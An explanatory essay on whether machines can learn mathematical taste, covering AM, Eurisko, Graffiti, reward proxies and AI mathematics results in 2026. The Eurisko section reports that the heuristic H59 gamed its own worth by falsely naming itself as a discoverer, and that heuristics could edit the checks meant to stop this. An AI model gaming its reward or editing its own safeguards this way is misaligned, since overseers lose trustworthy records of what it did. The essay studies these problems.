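# Can machines learn mathematical taste for reusable abstractions?

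## What mathematical taste is and why machines need it

Mathematical taste is the ability to recognize and propose results, definitions or research directions that are worth pursuing. Mathematicians use it when they pick a problem for a student or decide that a pattern deserves a name. Researchers have written programs to imitate it since the 1970s. Whether machines can learn it has become a more pressing question because software is now very good at proving statements but also needs a way to choose which ones to prove.

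A program can make new mathematical concepts forever by mechanically negating, combining and counting old ones, but nearly everything it defines will be useless. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, FERMAT, which has nine rules for making concepts. In whole-number arithmetic, one rule takes the relation "x times z equals y" and produces "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. A counting rule can turn this into the number of divisors of y, and a rule that fixes a value can then pick out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. The same rules can just as easily pick out the numbers with exactly 17 divisors, which are the sixteenth powers of primes. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and much of number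 theory depends on that fact, while very little depends on which numbers have 17 divisors.

### Proofs, proof assistants and the choice of statements

A definition names a pattern, as "prime" does. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed but nobody has yet proved. A proof derives a statement from axioms (the starting assumptions) and earlier results, using steps that rules of logic allow. A theorem is a statement with a proof, and a lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove other theorems. Definitions, lemmas and functions in computer code are all *abstractions*, meaning named representations of patterns that people or programs can reuse in new places. The *interestingness* of a concept, conjecture or theorem is how much attention it deserves, as people judge it or a program estimates it.

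A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean is the most relevant one here. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to be accepted by a small trusted component called the kernel. Because the kernel might contain a bug, Lean's developers also recommend exporting a proof and running it through several independent checkers. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean, as a single, collaboratively written body of definitions and theorems with machine-checked proofs, which contributors sort into files by area.

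This kind of checking now works on very large proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the primes is zero. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. One independent checker accepted all of it in under half an hour, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

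For that certification, people still had to read and understand the formula to judge whether it expresses what Riemann had in mind, because a checker can only confirm that a proof establishes a given formula. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement in Mathlib. A checker also doesn't assess whether the statement was worth 17 million lines.

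A machine can't get around this by proving everything and sorting the results afterwards, because there are too many true statements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. Take *k* true statements, join every pair with "and", and repeat with the new statements. Ignoring small factors, *j* rounds produce *k* to the power 2ʲ statements. Starting from ten statements, five rounds give about 10³² new ones, all true and all trivial to prove. A machine that looked at a billion of them every second would need around three million billion years. It therefore needs some sense of what is worth stating to guide its search from early on.

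### Three abilities

Mathematical taste can be split into three abilities: judging finished results, judging a new definition before anyone has used it, and proposing good definitions and statements. The split is useful because a program could have one ability and lack the others. Barkeshli and colleagues make similar distinctions. Their ten criteria for an autonomous mathematical discoverer include separate requirements that it prove theorems, propose new definitions, select a few of its proposals as discoveries, and explain its choices.

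Judging a finished result is probably the easiest of these, because the judge has the statement, the proof and everything the proof rests on. Experts do it quickly. When an OpenAI model refuted a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that Timothy Gowers, in commentary OpenAI had solicited, wrote that no earlier AI proof came close to its standard, and that Daniel Litt called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced on its own.

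A new definition is harder to evaluate because it makes no claim that could be true or false, and its worth lies mostly in theorems that nobody has stated yet. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career. What he ranks as his second-best theorem appeared in an unpublished preprint on Garside theory, an area of algebra. It was straightforward to state and took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part, he writes, was sensing that "something like" the theorem should exist and finding the framework in which it became easy to express. Two definitions from the preprint mattered more than the theorem. Other mathematicians adopted their language in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of the definitions to settle a classical problem in his field, which made his reputation. This is one mathematician's memory of his own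 work, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is, but it shows how counting theorems or hard proofs could miss the most valuable part of the work.

Proposing abstractions is a separate ability from judging them. A good judge might pick "prime" out of a list of a hundred properties of numbers, but only if "prime" is on the list. In principle, one can turn a judge into a proposer by generating candidates and keeping the best. But the number of trivial statements grows so quickly that this takes a lot of computation unless the generator already tends to produce good candidates.

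### What mathematicians have meant by value

Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, asks for two qualities in a significant idea, generality and depth. A general idea is part of many mathematical constructions and helps prove many different kinds of theorems. He found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with deeper ideas further down, and he distinguished depth from difficulty. The ideas behind Pythagoras's theorem are deep, though no modern mathematician finds them hard, while many theorems about whole-number solutions of equations are hard to prove but superficial. In a library such as Mathlib, a programmer might try to measure generality by counting an idea's uses, and depth by counting the layers beneath a theorem. Because Hardy separates depth from difficulty, proof length could be a misleading shortcut for measuring depth.

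Sixty-odd years later Tao, in *What is good mathematics?*, listed twenty-one things the phrase could mean and ended the list with "etc." Taste is on the list, along with rigour, beauty, good exposition, good conjectures and usefulness (his example is a lemma that later work will use repeatedly). He sees no obvious way to rank achievements along so many dimensions at once, partly because what a field needs depends on its state. One field may need solutions to pressing problems, while another has many disorganised results and needs a theory to organise them. Schools of mathematics also attract people who like the same things.

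Tao also offers a more hopeful, though tentative, conjecture that good mathematics in one sense tends to produce good mathematics in the others. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of any length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán had posed it as a conjecture, and Tao credits them with taste for pursuing the question. To prove it, Endre Szemerédi had to find a new way to approximate very large networks by simple ones. That tool, the regularity lemma, has since had many uses unrelated to the original problem. If Tao is right, a program that tracks one kind of value well might also pick up some of the others.

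Many mathematicians would say that all such analysis misses the point, because taste is tacit or belongs to a culture. Hardy thought that mathematicians can recognise a significant idea, but only after many years of familiarity with such ideas. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, writes that mathematicians define quality as a community, and that their definition has changed a great deal over time. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), a researcher reacting to a batch of AI proofs says of the problems, "I feel their importance in my bones".

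This seems a good argument against writing taste down as a formula. It is a weaker argument against learning taste from examples, which is how programs learned to recognise faces without a formula for a face. Mathematicians' choices leave a record, and Gangloff finds that a good part of it can be predicted from the results themselves. Culture still matters, though, because a program that learns from a community's choices will also learn its blind spots. Tao worries that any fixed definition of good mathematics would exclude exotic examples of real progress.

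### Where AI mathematics stood in late 2026

The geometry result of May 2026 came from a model belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and concerned a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946 about points in the plane exactly one unit apart. On 1 August the company released ten results, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a newer model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. A further release followed on 6 October, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, puts at 372 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average one took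 the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November.

Nearly all of this work answered questions that people had already asked. Quanta Magazine (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on problems posed by Erdős. Many entries in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, carry the name of a known conjecture or open problem. Gangloff argues more generally that AI contributions so far pursue a fixed objective within a relatively fixed conceptual framework, whereas mathematicians also change the framework by choosing the questions and definitions. Litt agrees that AI systems are arguably still weaker than people at building theories and asking questions, but he thinks mathematicians would be unwise to count on that gap lasting, given how fast the models are improving.

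OpenAI's October proof of the unique games conjecture, which comes with a Lean certificate, casts some doubt on the idea of a fixed framework. Subhash Khot conjectured, roughly, that when a problem involves satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper on the night of its release and told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code in this area is a redundant way of writing down a candidate solution, so that checking a few symbols will expose errors. She said that this one was neither of the standard codes, the long code and the short code.

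So a system can invent new machinery to reach a goal that someone else has set, much as Szemerédi did. But in October nobody could yet say whether the machinery was any good as an abstraction. Aaronson noted that hardly any human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper close to unreadable without AI help, and still suspected that there might be a proof using a different code that she considers natural. The regularity lemma earned its standing because people understood it and then used it elsewhere. The new code has no such record yet. The Riemann proof is in a worse position for now. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he dismissed it as unreadable.

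The proof also gives no evidence about choosing goals. Khot had to think of the conjecture, and other researchers had to see that it was worth years of work, largely because it would show that a whole range of optimisation problems are hard to approximate. A system that receives the conjecture as its target skips both steps. Moshkovitz mentioned that the same release contains hardness proofs for the main applications that do not rely on the conjecture. If so, part of the conjecture's value has changed since people first chose to pursue it, which is a problem for any attempt to give a conjecture a permanent score.

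### Rewards, proxies and gaming

Most attempts to give a program taste give it a number to increase. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called the *reward* after each one, and is trained to make high-scoring actions more likely. In FERMAT, Tsoukalas and colleagues list well-known concepts in advance, and the program gets a reward of 1 when it produces a concept on the list and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to dispute, but most steps earn nothing, and neither does a good concept that is new to mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore guide the search with a second score, which rates how interesting each new concept looks given what the program has found so far.

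A score of this kind is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the value we care about. Another proxy is the ratio of a proof's length to its statement's length, because a short statement with a long proof often says something surprising. But the ratio is also high for some results that hardly anyone cares about, such as the value of the millionth digit of π, which takes one short sentence to state and a very long calculation to prove.

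*Gaming* means raising a proxy without raising the value it stands for. Litt describes two pure cases. If the goal of mathematics were to prove theorems, a computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever, without regard to meaning. If the goal were to resolve open problems, the computer could first conjecture every possible statement in alphabetical order, so that each proof would resolve one. Gaming can also happen without anyone intending it. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep any worthless items it finds with high scores, and stronger searches find more of them. Researchers have studied this tendency mathematically.

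People also chase one or two good qualities at the expense of the rest. Tao sketches five imaginary and somewhat exaggerated fields that do this. In one, mathematicians generalise and refine results for their own sake while the subject drifts. In another, they revere the classical theorems and keep finding shorter, more elegant proofs of them without producing anything new. Both fields would look busy and successful for a while. Tao thinks that real fields mostly avoid this because neighbouring fields, and other ideas of what good mathematics is, keep challenging them. A program trained against a single fixed score faces no such challenge unless its designers provide one.

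## Hand-written rules of interest: AM and Eurisko

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, is the best-known attempt to write rules for mathematical taste by hand. Unlike FERMAT, it had no list of known concepts to find. Lenat gave it about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, many of them small judgements about what might deserve a closer look. AM started from simple ideas about sets, defined new concepts, looked for examples of them, and proposed a conjecture when the examples showed a pattern, but it did not prove anything (Lenat, 1976).

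### How AM chose its next task

AM stored each concept as a *frame*, a form with about 25 slots for such things as definitions, examples, generalisations and a numerical worth between 0 and 1000. Lenat supplied 115 concepts, including sets, equality, the composition of two operations, and *bags*, which are like sets but can contain the same element several times. He left most of the slots blank. Each task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept. With a couple of hundred concepts, there were thousands of possible tasks at any moment. Each took ten or twenty seconds of computer time, so AM could carry out only a small share of them.

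AM kept a queue of tasks, which Lenat called the agenda, and always took the one with the highest priority. It then ran whichever heuristics applied to the task's concept and slot. A heuristic could fill in entries, create a new concept or add a task to the queue, along with a reason that had a numerical rating. For example, one heuristic looked for yes-or-no tests that fewer than about 5% of cases passed. It proposed generalising such a test, because a slightly looser one might be more interesting. When AM tried its test for equal lists on 244 random pairs, only two passed. The rating for the heuristic's reason was three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363.

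One formula then turned the reasons for a task into a priority:

priority = R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

Here R is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, divided by 1000 and capped at 1. Lenat works through the task "check examples of primes", whose four reasons have ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500, giving R = 0.648. The worths of the action, slot and concept are 100, 700 and 800, so the bracketed term is 630 and the priority is about 408. The priority also set the task's budget, here roughly 40 seconds and 200 cells of memory. Lenat says the formula was a first guess that happened to work. He thought only its general shape mattered: a new reason should raise the priority but a repeated one should not, and tasks about concepts with higher worth should come first.

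The heuristics that estimate interestingness come closest to taste. *Heuristics* (1979), an appendix that puts AM's rules into English, includes this one: "A concept is boring if, after several attempts, only a couple examples are found." Another rule makes a concept more interesting if AM has "re-derived" it in a new way. Under a third, if nearly all sets of some kind have an interesting feature and one has none, that one is "interesting because of its unusual boringness".

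Most mathematicians would probably accept these as rules of thumb, and it is easy to think of exceptions. Perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, have fascinated people since antiquity, although there are only four of them below 10,000. The rule about scarce examples would count against them. Lenat's answer to such cases was to have many rules, so that another reason could outweigh a bad one. (HR, a program from the late 1990s, replaced worded rules like these with numerical measures.)

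### From sets to primes

Lenat lists all 256 tasks of one unusually good run of AM. The first 40 mostly produced examples of sets, bags and lists, and of operations on them. At task 41, AM looked for examples of equality and had great difficulty finding any, so it later tried to generalise equality. This produced several looser relations, including "same size" and "same first element".

The next step produced numbers. Canonize, one of the starting concepts, takes a loose test and a strict test and looks for a standard form, such that two objects pass the loose test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. With "same size" as the loose test and "equal" as the strict one, AM built a function that replaces every element of a bag with the symbol T. Two bags have the same size exactly when this function turns them into the same bag of Ts, so the bag (T T T) can stand for 3. AM defined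 the set of all such bags, and the user renamed it "Numbers".

AM arrived at arithmetic by restricting the bag operations to these new bags. Pouring two bags together became addition, and removing one bag from another became subtraction. AM found multiplication at task 57, while trying out ways to combine operations. This combination makes a copy of one bag for each element of another, so the total number of elements is the product of the two sizes. The same task also produced other combinations that Lenat calls "a bunch of losers".

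At task 90, AM inverted multiplication. The inverse maps each number to all the bags of numbers above 1 whose product is that number, so 12 maps to (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). At task 144, AM combined this inverse with a union operation, which gave the divisors of a number.

A heuristic about extreme cases then led AM to the primes. Roughly, the heuristic was that if some outputs of an operation are extreme for their kind, the set of inputs that lead to each one is worth defining. The outputs here were sets of divisors, and AM counted very small sets as extreme, so at task 149 it defined the numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. This heuristic gives a reason to look at numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, but not at numbers with 17.

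AM found no numbers with zero divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor. It found many numbers with two divisors but at first saw no pattern in them. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares. AM took their square roots, and every root had exactly two divisors. This coincidence raised the worth of both concepts. In a more detailed trace of the same discovery, the worth of "numbers with two divisors" rises from 100 to 600, and the user then names the concept "Primes".

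Later in the run, AM checked the bags that multiply to a given number and found that one of them always contained only primes. It then found that there was never more than one such bag. This is the unique factorisation of whole numbers. AM explored addition in a similar way and reached Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM also predicted that unique factorisation would be very useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". Both predictions came from a single template. When AM defined primes as an extreme case of divisors, the template attached a note that conjectures connecting primes with division or multiplication would be natural and useful. Goldbach's conjecture connects them with addition instead. The predictions show rather good judgement, but Lenat had put the principle behind them into the program, and he says that AM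 had few other principles like it.

### What AM found and where it stalled

Lenat estimates that AM defined about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 acceptable, two dozen significant, and 60 or 70 real failures. Nearly all the good ones were already well known. Lenat considered the main exception to be numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, the opposite extreme from primes. He had been sure they were uninteresting and disliked seeing AM spend time on them. But AM found a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat went on to develop a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. This is probably the best evidence that AM's combined heuristics could select concepts better than Lenat did.

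AM didn't get much further. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found nothing special about it, and dropped it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which halted its work in number theory. It also fell into loops. It rated Compose as interesting, composed it with itself, and then composed the result with itself, producing an operation that needs five other operations as inputs.

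In 1976, Lenat attributed AM's limitations to its heuristics, which had not kept up with its new concepts. Rules that work well for sets give little specific guidance about primes. A mathematician would learn new rules of thumb along the way, but AM could only fill in simple templates. Lenat describes heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight", and AM had no experience in the fields it had just entered.

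Lenat also altered AM to see which parts mattered. When he set every starting worth to 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Having AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks also made it about three times slower. He then kept every task the heuristics had ever proposed, had AM pick at random from all of them, and again set all the starting worths equal. AM became at least a hundred times slower, and Lenat judged that its intelligence had "totally collapsed". When he removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers.

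So AM's taste seems to have depended less on the exact numbers than on the reasons that heuristics attached to tasks and the choice of starting concepts. Some of the heuristics seem to have been general, since AM found congruent and similar triangles after Lenat added a few ideas from plane geometry and no new heuristics. But he judged all these runs by watching them, and he warns that AM was too ad hoc for the figures to have much significance.

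### Who deserves the credit

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, which questioned whether the published descriptions of AM matched the program. Lenat had described a simple control loop and a body of general, uniform rules. Ritchie and Hanna found the accounts unclear or inconsistent about how the rules worked, and they suspected that important steps, including the one that produced the concept of number, relied on special-purpose code. If so, other researchers could not repeat the work or tell which ideas had made it succeed.

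Lenat's own texts support part of this criticism. His thesis presents the heuristics as separate rules, but he explains that he could not easily measure what each one contributed because many were "interwoven with each other into large program pieces". Canonize, which produced numbers, has its own section of heuristics in the appendix *Heuristics*. Lenat admits in the same appendix that AM could turn only a small class of definitions into procedures for generating examples. When AM needed such a procedure for another definition, "the author simply supplied whatever rules would be required".

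Lenat also says that AM received no help from the user in its best run, but his task list contradicts this. It records that AM asked the user for a better way to compute square roots (task 137), and that the user also supplied methods for factorising numbers (task 142) and finding divisors (task 146). The last two are directly relevant to discovering primes. A method for finding divisors does not show that numbers with two divisors are interesting, so AM still had to discover that itself. The help may still have mattered, because AM's own methods were slow and the patterns only showed up once it had plenty of examples.

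Lenat and John Seely Brown replied to the criticism in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also in 1984. Their main explanation, which Lenat had already given in *EURISKO* (1983), concerns Lisp, the programming language that AM used. AM stored the definition of a concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tests whether something is an example of it. The code for "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Changing "set" to "list" in both places makes the code define lists of lists, which is another sensible concept.

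AM made changes like this without access to what the code meant. Many of the results made sense anyway, because Lisp is based on the mathematics of functions and can express a lot of basic mathematics in a line or two. If useful concepts are short expressions in a language, small changes to one will often produce another. Lenat concedes that, from this point of view, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

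The same explanation gives a second reason for the stall. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind change to half a page of code rarely produces anything meaningful. This is compatible with the 1976 diagnosis, since better heuristics might have steered AM towards the few changes that still worked. But it suggests that another remedy would be to find a new vocabulary that makes the definitions short again.

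Lenat also came to think that AM's discoveries in arithmetic were less impressive than they looked. He warns that discovery will look easier than it is if a program starts with a representation that suits its field. AM started with bags, which are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

Kenneth Haase, at MIT, took the analysis further by rebuilding Eurisko, AM's successor, from first principles in a program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1986) he described such programs as searches that keep changing the space they search, since every new concept becomes material for the next round. The representation therefore has to let the program take apart and recombine new concepts as easily as old ones. AM met this requirement until its definitions became too long.

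Much of AM's taste therefore seems to have come from its representation, which determined which ideas AM could reach through small changes. The heuristics still mattered, because Lisp made the numbers with two divisors easy to reach along with a great many worthless concepts, and the heuristics had to separate them. The experiment with random tasks suggests how badly AM did without that selection.

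AM's results also depend partly on how Lenat read the output. A person who knows number theory will recognise primes in a concept that AM had labelled "2-Div", and will remember it better than the concepts printed around it. Lenat also chose which run to present and tidied the wording of his main example. But AM had raised the worth of 2-Div before anyone called it primes, and Lenat reports that AM ended up rating the failures far below the successes. This is some evidence of real selection by AM, though Lenat both wrote the rating rules and decided which concepts had succeeded.

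For decades, outsiders couldn't check any of this against the code. In 2023 the source of both AM and Eurisko turned up in a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory computer, and enthusiasts have since got the programs running on a revived version of Lenat's Lisp system. That doesn't yet settle who deserves the credit. To find out, someone would need to run the programs many times, with and without the user's help, and have people rate the resulting concepts without knowing the source of each.

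### Turning the search on the heuristics

Lenat began Eurisko in 1976 to supply what he thought AM lacked. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the model behind it, in which a discoverer, like AM, gathers examples, looks for patterns, forms conjectures and makes new definitions "that shorten the statement of the most useful conjectures". Eurisko was also supposed to create new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, change how it represented knowledge.

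To make this possible, Lenat represented every heuristic as a concept with slots, so that heuristics could work on each other as they did on sets or numbers. For a long time the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, each of which could contain more than a page of Lisp, so blind changes nearly always ruined it. Lenat gradually split the code into many specialised slots, shrinking the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. This fits the Lisp explanation well, although he was also improving other parts of the system during the same six years.

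In one case, Eurisko learned new heuristics from its own mistake. It had a rule that an operator with a long record of success is worth generalising, and it applied this rule to a heuristic called H12. It replaced "and" with "or" in the quick check for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and created several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

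### How H59 got its score

Each heuristic in Eurisko had a worth, and other things being equal the program gave priority to those with higher worth. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly rose to 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't at first see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

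Lenat doesn't give a formula for how Eurisko assigned credit, but the story implies that it worked like this. Eurisko rated a conjecture, whose record named the heuristics that had discovered it. If the rating was high, Eurisko raised the worth of the heuristics named there, which made it more likely to use them again. A heuristic's worth was meant to reflect how much it helped to find good conjectures, but Eurisko could only read the names on the record. Those names were a reasonable proxy as long as a heuristic had to help in order to be listed.

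H59 got onto the list without contributing to the discoveries. If ten other heuristics each find one good conjecture, H59's name is on all ten conjectures and each of the other names is on only one. H59 doesn't have to be able to find anything, because it only needs to read the ratings that other parts of the program have already produced.

The conjectures were as good as before, so a person who looked only at Eurisko's discoveries would have noticed nothing wrong. But Eurisko now had false information about its own heuristics. H59's false worth of 999 would give it computer time that other heuristics could have used. It might also have led to more rules of the same kind, because Eurisko tried to generalise whatever had a record of success.

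Eurisko favoured heuristics with high worth, and heuristics could edit the records that determined their worth. The search was therefore likely to eventually find one that raised its own worth this way, as H59 did, even though nobody wrote it to cheat.

Adding a check, such as crediting a heuristic only if it ran before the conjecture appeared, would not have reliably fixed this, because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any such check. A new heuristic that deleted the check, or altered the times it relied on, would gain a high worth from undeserved credit, as H59 had. A second check to protect the first would have the same weakness. Lenat reports that this "finessing" was particularly difficult to prevent. In the end his group set up a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

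This solves the problem of editable safeguards, because the search can't select a change that no heuristic can make. It also removed Eurisko's chance to improve its own control code, which Lenat had made editable for that purpose. The loss was probably small in practice, since he writes that Eurisko's attempts to modify that code had "always resulted in bugs".

But protecting the code doesn't improve the proxy. A heuristic might still run early on every topic, contribute something trivial to each conjecture, and earn credit within the rules. Lenat doesn't describe such a case or report a test for one. His group caught H59 because its score looked remarkable and they checked what it was doing. That check was a simple forerunner of more general tests for gaming.

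Eurisko also produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this was one of the first it eliminated.

### A score from outside: the Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so nobody could search the designs systematically. Lenat hand-coded 146 concepts about the game, then let Eurisko design fleets, simulate battles between them, and turn the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

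Here worth depended on the results of simulated battles. Energy guns, for instance, began with a worth of 500. Many simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Fleets that relied on energy guns lost, and the guns' worth fell to 100.

Most human entrants in 1981 had fleets of about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. The second exchange left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

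Some of Eurisko's best ideas exploited peculiarities of the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to keep the ship fighting. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then effectively start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

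Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score was for. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and these designs won it under rules that the players had agreed to. He says that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real naval design. If the aim had been to learn about real fleets, the crew of 101 would clearly have raised the score without serving that aim. The organisers apparently cared about something in between. They were unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won, and they made rule changes, including a ban on repairs. In 1982 Eurisko used some of its general design rules to find new loopholes, and won again with a fleet of mostly fast and completely unarmoured ships.

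H59 also exploited a loophole, but by changing the record Eurisko used to calculate H59's worth. No heuristic could change the result of a tournament battle. A design that won simulated battles only because of an error in Eurisko's simulator would have failed against real opponents. The tournament was therefore a good test of the fleet, but a less clean test of the program, because Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

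In mathematics, Eurisko could not get a score by playing opponents. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics. One was that if a program will use the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which AM had also been unable to find. Lenat thought that earlier mathematicians might have left too little that was easy to find, or that the rigid, traditional way he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge might be to blame.

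## Scoring concepts and conjectures: Graffiti, HR and scores found by search

Lenat's AM and Eurisko relied on large collections of hand-written rules, and it is still hard to say which rules produced their results. Graffiti, which the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the mid-1980s, is much simpler. It makes one kind of conjecture and selects among them mostly by a comparison that a reader can repeat by hand. It has also led to far more new mathematics than either AM or Eurisko.

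### How Graffiti chooses its conjectures

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges linking some pairs of them. An *invariant* is a number that depends only on the pattern of links, such as the number of vertices. Graffiti has a store of graphs and a list of invariants, and proposes inequalities between the invariants. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) gives three forms that Fajtlowicz used: I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K, and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter is an invariant or the number 1.

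Even formulas this short produce far too many conjectures. If I ≤ J holds for every stored graph, then so does I ≤ J + 1, and so does any inequality that adds something positive on the right. Fajtlowicz's remedy was a rule called the Dalmatian heuristic. Suppose Graffiti is looking for upper bounds on an invariant α and has already kept α ≤ r₁, α ≤ r₂ and so on. It keeps a new candidate α ≤ q only if

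- α(G) ≤ q(G) for every stored graph G, and
- on at least one stored graph, q(G) is smaller than every rᵢ(G).

The first condition tests whether the conjecture is true, but only against the stored graphs. The second requires new information, meaning that the new bound must be tighter than all the old ones for at least one graph. In Fajtlowicz's account, quoted in *The Optimist* (2024), the program checks for new information before it checks for truth. When it accepts a conjecture, it moves any less informative ones to a separate store, in case someone later refutes the new one.

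*Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) tabulates invariants for nine small graphs. Three of them are enough to show how the rule works: a triangle, a path of three vertices, and a "double star", which is two linked centres, each joined to two more vertices that have no other edges. Let n be the number of vertices and α the independence number, which is the largest number of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Let μ be the largest number of edges with no two sharing a vertex, and let δ and Δ be the smallest and largest number of edges at any one vertex.

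| | Triangle | Path | Double star |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| μ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| n | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| n − μ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| n − δ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Δ² | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The candidate α ≤ μ fails on the path, so Graffiti discards it. It accepts α ≤ n because there is no other bound to compare it with yet. The bound α ≤ n − μ is tighter on all three graphs, so it replaces α ≤ n. Graffiti also keeps α ≤ n − δ, which is looser on the double star (5 against 4) but tighter on the triangle (1 against 2). The last candidate, α ≤ Δ², holds on all three graphs but is never tighter than the bounds already kept, so Graffiti rejects it. That bound is also false in general, since a path of nine vertices has α = 5 and Δ² = 4.

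Both surviving conjectures are true of every graph and have short proofs. An independent set can contain at most one end of any edge, so each of the μ separate edges has at least one end outside the set. Any vertex in the set has at least δ neighbours, all of which must be outside the set.

On every stored graph, at least one of the two surviving bounds now equals α. No bound that is true of these graphs can be tighter, so Graffiti would reject any further upper bound on α, however deep, until someone added a graph. Adding two triangles joined by an edge would let it accept new bounds, since α is 2 there and the surviving bounds give 3 and 4. The choice of stored graphs therefore matters as much as the rule. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that Graffiti kept only graphs that had been counterexamples to earlier conjectures.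 This seems a good policy, because every refutation then allows Graffiti to accept new conjectures.

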